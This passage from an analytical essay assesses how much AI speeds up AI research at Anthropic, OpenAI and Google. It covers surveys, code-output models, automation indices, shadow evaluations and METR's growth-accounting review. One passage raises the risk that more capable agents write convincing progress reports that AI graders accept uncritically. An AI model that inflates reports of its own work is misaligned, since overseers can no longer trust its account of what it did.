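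The survey's most important question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) criticises this question because the lowest probability staff could choose was "<50% chance". An employee who thought replacement almost impossible therefore gave the same answer as one who put it at 45%. METR also notes that staff were told the survey would help to rule a stricter safety level in or out, and that a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Both could have encouraged staff to understate what the model could do.

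Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR considered the small sample, the framing and the follow-ups minor problems. Its significant concerns were that the answers were coarse and that people may not be able to judge AI's effect on their own work. It agreed that the model posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research, but only because of other evidence, including months of public use.

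Such a survey can be biased in either direction. Anthropic's framing may have led staff to understate the model's ability to replace a researcher, while METR's 2025 trial suggests that people overstate how much AI speeds them up. METR added that even if "no" is the correct answer, AI could still speed up research a lot. For example, research could go much faster if AI carried out all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

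Anthropic polled a larger group of 130 research staff in March 2026. *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent estimated they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The estimate covers only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it excludes extra tasks that people take on only because AI makes them easy. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

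Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one straightforward reading of "four times", which is that Anthropic would be equally well off if its technical staff lost AI but could work four hours for every hour they work now, without getting tired. That is a much stronger claim than that people finish typical coding tasks four times as fast. Staff who answered with their coding in mind could have been right about that and still badly overstated their overall productivity gain.

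### Why a share of code is not a speed-up

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Google's figure was 75% in April 2026. These figures show that programmers have changed how they work, but don't measure how much faster they have become.

The share of code that AI writes does not determine how much it speeds up a programmer. If AI writes 80% of her code but she spends all the time she saves on checking it, she finishes the program no sooner than she would have without AI, so the speed-up is zero. If she instead writes as much by hand as before and AI adds code on top, the same 80% share means that she produces five times as much code.

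Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million commits. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. If people had kept writing as many functions as before, the total number would have risen by about 41%. According to the summary of *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), AI actually raised output by 3.6%. The first figure counts functions and the second counts contributions to online projects, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the AI code replaced code that people would have written themselves.

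Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed on its blog that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. A reader objected that this would require the quality of committed code to have fallen badly, even though good companies hold developers responsible for what they submit. That doesn't quite follow, because code can be correct and tidy and still do something that hardly anyone needs.

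### From faster coding to faster research

If AI really does make coding much faster, Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the effect on the whole job:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding used to take a fraction f of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. For example, if coding is half the job and becomes ten times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times faster. If coding becomes a hundred times faster, the overall speedup is about 1.98, and it can never exceed 2. By the same formula, a researcher who is truly four times as fast must have had help with at least three quarters of the job.

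Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. But a researcher who can code quickly might test ten versions of an idea instead of spending a day working out which is best. The extra code replaces some of the thinking, so the gain can exceed Amdahl's limit.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this possibility to estimate uplift from Anthropic's code output. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) treated research as the result of two inputs, code and everything else, and combined them with a Cobb-Douglas function. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. Uplift is then:

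U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

M is the growth in code output and β is the share of time that coding took before AI.

Kwa repeated the calculation with other values of the elasticity of substitution, σ:

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour that would explain the eightfold output | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
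| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The estimated uplift hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time away from coding, so only an enormous coding speed-up could explain why they still produce eight times as much code. That speed-up frees a lot of time for the rest of the job. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend more time coding, so a modest speed-up is enough to explain the output. The effects of speed-up and substitutability on the uplift almost cancel when code output grows about eightfold, which Kwa calls a mathematical coincidence.

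The estimate is much more sensitive to β, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is very unsure of it. The Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 4.3 if coding took 70% of their time, 2 if it took a third, and 1.9 if it took 30%. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers spend their time.

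Kwa also has to assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. Anthropic says its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. Among ten developers in METR's 2025 trial, completed tasks contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Adjusting for this with a central figure of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to 4.4-fold, and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the recent rise, because output per person grew from 2.5 to 8 times the old level after AI was already writing most of the code.

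He finds it harder to rule out that people are writing code of little use. METR's own staff generate tools and extra analyses that they would never have written by hand. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude delivered over 800 fixes that made a type of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic presents them as work that would not otherwise have happened, so they did not save the company four years of work.

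Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, but some of his colleagues disagree. Nate Rush, a co-author of the 2025 trial, suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of the rest has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much real code, which gives an uplift of about 1.6 in Kwa's formula. Other readers pointed out that much of Anthropic's new code may belong to commercial products such as Claude Code, which don't directly advance research. They also questioned the assumption that staff divide their time in the way that best serves research, since companies can easily notice and praise merged code.

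The GitHub data supports the critics. If Kwa's formula applied to those developers, writing 17.3 times as many lines would make them about 4.2 times as productive, but they published only 1.3 times as many releases. Demirer and colleagues also estimated an elasticity of 0.25, below the 0.5 that Kwa treats as the lowest plausible value. In his model, 0.25 would mean that Anthropic's researchers code about 270 times as fast as before and spend only 1.5% of their time on it. He would say that nobody works like that, so the true elasticity must be higher, but the numbers could also mean that much of the extra code has little value. Telling which explanation is right would require examining a sample of the code. One reader proposed asking an AI to delete every unnecessary line from old and new code, then comparing how much remained.

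Kwa's estimate may also be too low, because it assumes AI helps only with coding. If AI made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, his uplift of 2.83 would rise to 3.22. Research as a whole would speed up by less than that, because it needs compute for experiments as well as labour. Kwa uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which progress grows with labour to the power 0.55. Under this rule, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

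## How to measure how much AI research AI does by itself

Uplift measures how much more a researcher gets done with AI, but not how closely she has to direct it. A researcher with an uplift of 2.5 might correct the AI every few minutes, or she might hand it a project on Monday and read the results on Friday. The difference matters for the feedback loop because if somebody has to step in every hour, the number of people limits how many AI workers a laboratory can use, however many chips it owns.

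It helps to divide research into six steps: choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it, interpreting the results and deciding what to do next. Suppose a researcher suspects that reordering the training data would make a model better at mathematics. She picks this question over twenty others and decides which model sizes to compare. She writes the code and keeps the runs going when machines fail. Then she works out whether a two-point gain is real or noise, and either drops the idea or tests it on a larger model.

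AI companies have begun to publish ratings of how much of their own research AI does. These ratings cover real work, but outsiders can't check them. Outside researchers, and sometimes the companies, also test AI by giving it a piece of research and seeing how far it gets. The results are easier to check, but each test covers only a small part of research.

### Anthropic's automation index

Epoch AI drew up a list of more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and development, in six categories, and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index that applies Epoch's rating scale to the company's own work. The levels, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes them, run from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5,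 with no human in the loop:

- At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds a problem, works out what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys the solution.

Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5.

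The index can count Claude as leading a task even though a person decided what to study by writing the prompt. For example, if a researcher asks Claude to find out why a model's score fell on one test, and Claude does the whole investigation, Claude has led the task. The 26% therefore doesn't mean that Claude directs a quarter of Anthropic's research.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A model might take a confident progress report at face value or miss a correction made in conversation. Such errors would distort the trend less if they stayed constant from February to August, but they could grow if more capable agents write more convincing reports.

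A change in the mix of work can also change the share of tasks that AI leads. Suppose a team does 100 tasks a month and AI leads one of them. The team then adds 34 small clean-up jobs that nobody would have done by hand, and AI leads them all. AI now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, although nothing has changed in the original hundred. Anthropic's staff do use Claude for work that would not otherwise have happened, so this may explain some of the rise from under 1% to 26%. But the rise is too large to attribute to new clean-up jobs alone without evidence that there were a great many of them.

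METR's investigators spent 11 weeks in the autumn studying Anthropic's research and broadly agreed with the company about autonomy. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that people remained in control and that AI contributed mostly as a research assistant. They also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

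### OpenAI's automated research intern

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set itself the goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, says the company has reached it. OpenAI counts a system as an intern if it can complete clearly specified research tasks while people direct it, some of them long enough to occupy a skilled researcher for "a few days". (The label is separate from the levels of AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.)

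According to OpenAI's data, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked until June, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. But running time measures input, since an agent that spends six hours on a dead end still adds six hours to the total.

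Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several groups. However, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. Even if agents had succeeded at 80% of the tasks in this group, they would have completed under 40% without help.

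This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, because an intern works under direction and human interns need help too. But it limits how much autonomy the claim implies, since four to eight hours is much shorter than the "few days" in the definition. OpenAI does not separate trivial interventions, such as granting access to a file, from major ones, such as a researcher telling the agent that its whole approach is wrong. Only the major ones would suggest that the agent couldn't do the task.

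In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam reads the same success rates as a sign of stagnation, because he finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time stayed near 15 minutes. Success rates could still have risen overall, as they did, if agents went from 40% to 60% on four-hour tasks, for example, and stayed at 80% on 15-minute tasks. Researchers also hand over harder work as agents improve, so a one-hour task from July may be less routine than one from January. Naam's figure is good evidence that people still have to check most of what agents deliver, but weaker evidence that the agents have stopped improving.

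Anthropic's results from its own staff look better, but they don't show whether Claude needs less help than OpenAI's agents, because the two companies sort tasks differently and each uses its own AI as the judge. Anthropic says Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks, those with no clear specification, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success only if Claude clearly finished the job without needing corrections.

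Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. That is believable for tasks somebody has already defined. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

### Writing and running the code

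AI's autonomy is easiest to show in coding, because a computer can check the result. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

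Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold speed-up as a real-world gain in training speed, since it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The gap between the model and people is also smaller than it looks, because speed-ups multiply. Three successive 4-fold improvements would make the code 64 times as fast, so the model's result is equivalent to slightly less than three human results in a row, although later improvements are usually harder to find. Anthropic doesn't give a figure for a person or team with several weeks. The test does show rapid progress on a fixed task, and that AI can now go through many rounds of this kind of work alone.

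AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has done such optimisation in a real system. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores each new version with an automatic test, and bases further changes on the best ones. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

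This was a true feedback loop, in which Gemini helped to speed up the training of Gemini. But the figures imply that the calculation took up only about 5% of training time, so speeding it up could save at most that much. It would take about seventy successive gains of 1% to double the efficiency of training. AlphaEvolve also improved how Google schedules jobs across its data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. These savings are valuable at Google's scale but far too small to noticeably accelerate AI progress.

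Larger claims have come with less detail. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this contribution.

Running experiments involves a lot of repair work, and AI now does much of it. Several OpenAI teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a short prompt and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, it found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days. We can't tell from such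 anecdotes how often agents fail, but the decline in requests for help suggests they often succeed.

OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. That increase is harder to attribute to AI, because OpenAI's available compute grew substantially over the same period.

### Designing experiments when there is a score to aim for

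In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which AI agents designed the experiments as well as running them. The problem came from AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, and researchers study this by having a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. The floor is the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap it closed:

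share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. Claude agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, recovered 97%. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and decided what to try after each result, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

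The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, while two people working ordinary hours put in about 80 hours in a week. The agents had about ten times as long, so the study can't show that they were better per hour. That hardly matters to a company if agent hours are cheap and plentiful. A more serious limitation is that the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells. A search that can test thousands of variations against one score may find a method that works mainly under the conditions in which the score was measured.

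Still, the agents handled every step from designing an experiment to choosing the next one. They could do this because they got a score after every attempt and could see whether they were getting closer to the goal. Most measures of automated research depend on such a score. Kirgis and colleagues list tests in which agents enter data science competitions, reproduce published studies or speed up the training of small models, and software can score the results of all these tests.

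### Research without a score

One way to test whether AI can do open-ended research is to have it write papers and submit them to scientific conferences. Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 submitted three manuscripts to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at a major language-research conference, with humans helping to prepare the manuscript and answer reviewers.

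Acceptance at a conference is a noisy measure. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. A system whose papers each had a 10% chance of acceptance would have an 88% chance of getting at least one of 20 papers accepted.

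Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded the results. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the tabular data given to a model no longer resembles the data it was trained on.

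Each agent had six days, web access, $3,000 for its running costs and a separate budget for experiments. It could send drafts to several AI reviewers. The original authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, except with one bug in the software that ran them. They surveyed the literature, repaired machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators for predictions, and nine of the eleven who answered the question about engineering had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

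The agents failed at the steps around the engineering. They began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' early ideas, but tested them on small or artificial data sets and gave up too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few signals, and when none worked, it concluded that no useful signal of that kind existed, which its human reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their running budget unspent.

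The AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts but listed them alongside minor complaints, and the agents gave the serious and minor problems similar weight. When told that an experiment was unsound, an agent usually narrowed its claims and added caveats instead of designing a better experiment. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance.

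The agents interpreted some results well. When one agent got a result that seemed to overturn its main finding, it checked the statistics and found an error. The agents also dropped attractive claims that the evidence contradicted, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented data. The agents were much better at judging whether a single result was correct than whether a set of results answered the research question.

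Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written what they were grading, and they may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, so the result does not seem peculiar to one model. Companies have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. In November, METR found that none of the evaluations designed by AI were useful to its staff, which suggests that the weakness remains.

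The results of this study and Anthropic's April study are compatible. In the April study, the agents received a score after each attempt, and better scores meant better research. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide what counted as a good answer. Which study is the better guide to automation therefore depends on how much of a laboratory's work comes with a usable score, a share that Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. Making training code faster clearly comes with such a score, but deciding that reasoning models were worth building probably didn't, at least until somebody had a prototype.

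### Research taste

Research taste is skill at choosing ideas and experiments worth pursuing. It matters most when a researcher picks a question or decides what to do next, and it has been measured less than any other part of AI research.

Most evidence on the choice of research questions is about who chooses them. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. When it sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning was a minimal fraction. This shows that researchers rarely delegate planning, but not whether agents would be bad at it. A plan is also short compared with the code that carries it out, so planning would be a small share of the output even if AI did all of it.

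Anthropic has tested how well Claude models make the smaller decisions within a research project. It took 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

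These percentages can't be read as a contest between AI and typical human judgement, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had done badly. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The two results can be combined in a rough calculation. If a fraction q of all research decisions were like the weak ones, a model would make the better choice in this fraction of cases:

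0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

This exceeds one half only when q is above 68%, so researchers are still the better judges overall unless they go wrong in about two thirds of their decisions.

The judge's hindsight makes even this uncertain. The judge had evidence that the researcher's path led to a detour, but none of where the model's suggestion would have led. An untried idea looks better if the known alternative failed and worse if it succeeded. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more reliable than either number alone, since the same bias applied to both models. It suggests that AI is getting better at choosing the next step within a session. Choosing a research programme that may take a year to produce results could be a different skill.

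Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even without good research taste. In its view, most progress comes from enlarging a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas as important as the transformer come years apart. If setting directions took people 5% of the original effort and AI did the rest almost instantly, research could go up to 20 times as fast under Amdahl's law, provided there was enough compute for the experiments.

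That calculation assumes that faster research requires no more decisions. But somebody has to interpret the result of every extra experiment, and a laboratory that runs 20 times as many experiments may face 20 times as many choices. Anthropic already reports more new ideas and tools than it can pursue. AI could help sort them, but the shadow evaluations don't show whether AI reviewers can tell good work from bad. The AI reviewers and the human experts rejected the same two papers, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

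Training AI to have better research taste is hard for the same reason that measuring it is. A developer can reward a model for faster code within minutes, but may have to wait months to learn whether a research direction was a good one, and never learns what the rejected directions would have produced. Anthropic's test avoids the wait by comparing the suggestions without running the steps the models proposed. A laboratory would have to carry out both the model's and the researchers' choices to find out which were better, and that would use scarce experiment compute on ideas its own researchers had turned down.

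## How to find the cause of a speed-up: METR's assessment of Anthropic

If a company's models improve faster in the year its researchers get better AI, the AI may still not be the reason. The company has probably also bought more chips, hired more people and changed how it trains its models. An analyst who wants to know the cause can work through the inputs in order:

1. List everything that could make progress faster.
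2. For each input, check whether its own growth rate rose at about the time progress sped up.
3. Estimate how much that change would add to the pace.
4. Treat the remainder as the most that AI could have contributed, and compare it with direct evidence of uplift.

The second step concerns growth rates, because an input that keeps growing at its old rate adds no more to progress each year than it did before. If training compute tripled every year both before and after the speed-up, it could account for half of all progress but none of the acceleration. Economists use the same procedure, called growth accounting, to divide a country's growth among labour, capital and technology. Its weakness is that the remainder, the growth left unexplained by the measured inputs, includes every measurement error and the effect of every input that nobody thought to measure.

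Outsiders can rarely do this for an AI company, because the figures are secret. METR got many of them from Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, so the investigation took roughly half a person-year. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

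Zvi quotes METR's summary of the data it saw, which covers most of the possible causes:

- **Capabilities:** benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amount that agents spent on them.
- **Methods:** the history of gains in pretraining, reinforcement learning, and the efficient use of chips and data.
- **Compute:** training compute in each of many areas, and spending over time on running AI agents.
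- **People:** headcount, and which staff Anthropic credited with which advances.
- **AI's help:** staff surveys by team, counts of code and pull requests, and documents on research that AI had done by itself.

METR also interviewed about fifteen important staff members. The topics were fixed in advance and excluded the most sensitive matters. In a few cases Anthropic refused to hand over relevant information. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore relied heavily on Anthropic's own numbers and on two Anthropic researchers who spent a lot of time collecting and explaining them.

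In return for the access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR kept the right to state its main conclusions, to say that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's findings did depend on the redacted material. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

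Access to the redacted evidence did not settle the question. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. Outsiders, who cannot see this evidence, have to trust METR's judgement despite that uncertainty.

### What METR found

METR did not expect to find much of a speed-up. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (roughly, "AI development is advancing ever faster"), uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, explains that returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so a marked acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast. By the end of the project, most of the METR staff working on it thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025,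 though some disagreed. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
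| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |

If METR's method is right, the estimate could still vary by chance between 1.5 and 2.8. Varying the method gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A sceptic therefore has a stronger case for questioning the method than for blaming noise, because an estimate of 1.1 would leave almost no speed-up to explain.

The overall judgement also rests on redacted evidence that isn't in the table. METR says the judgement might be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, or too low because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

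Anthropic's own estimates had been lower, at least in public. In the risk report it published in August, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold at a doubling. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed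 that threshold.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's figure is higher than the one Anthropic published, so it is less likely that METR simply repeated a flattering account from its host.

### Why the public index shows less

Epoch's public index shows no comparable change since GPT-5. The two results are compatible because they differ in whose models they track, which models they include and what they test.

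Much of the gap disappears if we count only Anthropic's public models in Epoch's index. Those models gained about 22 points a year from September 2025 to June 2026, 1.7 times their earlier pace. The frontier as a whole could have kept its old pace while Anthropic caught up.

Unreleased models account for another part. According to Infobae, the safety document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and METR got 1.9 because it added newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October respectively. All three fall at the end of the period, where a point has the most influence on the slope of a line.

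Dating the models inconsistently would therefore matter a good deal. If analysts dated the older models by release but the newer ones by the end of training, three months before they would normally be released, an acceleration of about 1.5 would look like 1.9. Consistent dating removes this error. Including old internal models also helps, and METR had at least one, from 2022.

The two indices also measure different skills, if Todd is right that Anthropic's gives more weight to coding and Epoch's to mathematics. Anthropic trains its models for work that is closer to coding than to mathematics, so their scores on its index may rise faster than their general ability.

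### Training compute

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This is its firmest claim about the cause.

Some arithmetic makes this claim easier to believe. Suppose training compute used to triple every year and supplied half of Anthropic's progress, with better methods supplying the rest. To double total progress by itself, compute would have to contribute three times as much as before. Its growth, counted in doublings per year, would have to triple, which means growing 3³ = 27-fold in a year. A change that large would be hard to miss in the internal records METR had seen.

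A smaller change in compute could still have helped. If the company had raised yearly growth from threefold to fivefold, compute's contribution would have risen by a factor of 1.46 and total progress by about 1.23. If METR is right that compute growth did not speed up at all, that rules this out too. But outsiders can't check the figures, and METR's statement is about total compute. A company can get more progress from the same growth in compute by moving chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which would count as a change of method.

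### Inference and experiment compute

METR's statement does not resolve Ball's objection about inference compute. He is right that laboratories have expanded this compute enormously, but the expansion could have raised the measured pace in three different ways.

More inference compute means more AI labour, so a speed-up that comes from it is still due to AI. But the extra labour can come from more chips as well as from better AI. Suppose the AI labour available to researchers grew twelvefold because the company ran six times as many copies and each copy did twice as much useful work. AI would cause the resulting speed-up, but most of the growth in labour would come from buying and renting chips. Only the doubling in each copy's useful work would come from the loop in which better AI builds better AI.

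Inference compute also produces training data. A model that writes millions of practice problems improves its successor without helping any researcher think. Most people would count this as AI improving AI, although measures of uplift don't include it.

Finally, agents can use more computation on each test question, which raises scores even if the underlying model stays the same. An index that doesn't account for the extra computation will count this as progress. METR could look for this effect because its data included how much agents spent on the benchmark tasks.

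Experiment compute is a more serious alternative explanation for the speed-up than any of these. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips for testing ideas, they would have found better methods sooner even without AI assistants. If research speed is a Cobb-Douglas function that weights labour and experiment compute equally, having twice as many chips for experiments as the old trend implied would make research about 1.4 times as fast. METR's published statement of confidence covers only training compute. METR also reported no sign that experiment compute would hold progress back in the next twelve months, which suggests that Anthropic was not short of it.

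### Headcount

A company can also speed up by hiring, provided it hires faster than before. Anthropic was already growing quickly in the baseline period, so the old pace includes the effect of that growth.

Extra hiring would have to be enormous to explain a doubling in the rate of progress. If better methods used to supply half of progress, they would have to arrive three times as fast. If labour and compute are equally important, that would take nine times as many researchers as the old trend implied. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that the human workforce kept growing at about its old rate. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have produced such a speed-up at Anthropic, because ten people who share a task spend much of their time coordinating.

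Total headcount would not show the effect of a few exceptional recruits, or of one discovery that made all later work easier. METR could look into this because it had seen which staff Anthropic credited with particular advances. Its findings from that record are not public, so the case against hiring as a main cause depends mostly on how large an effect hiring would need to have had.

### New training methods

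METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. A new way of training is an obvious candidate. Companies were still expanding reinforcement learning, although *METR Time Horizons* had predicted the boost from this would be temporary.

The boost from reinforcement learning can explain only part of the change. The baseline period runs to October 2025, so it already includes the first year of reasoning models. To double the pace again, reinforcement learning would have had to contribute much more after that date than before. A temporary boost should also have begun to weaken by now, but METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further.

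The timing also makes it harder to argue that AI is the main cause. The faster trend starts in October 2025, but in February 2026 Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research tasks, and most of the rise in code output came later. AI can therefore hardly have been the main cause at the start. If it is the main cause now, either other causes faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew, which kept the pace near 1.9 all year, or the pace began lower and ended higher, with 1.9 as the average. A single straight line through a year of scores cannot distinguish between these cases. In the second case, Anthropic is now moving faster than METR's headline figure.

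The contributions of methods and AI are also hard to separate in principle. Suppose a researcher has an idea for a training method, Claude runs two hundred experiments to make it work, and the researcher chooses the best version. The gain could be credited to either the method or the AI. A fair estimate of Claude's contribution would compare the result with what the researcher would have found by the same date without Claude, which nobody observes.

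### An unusually slow start

METR gives another reason why it might be overstating the change: Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

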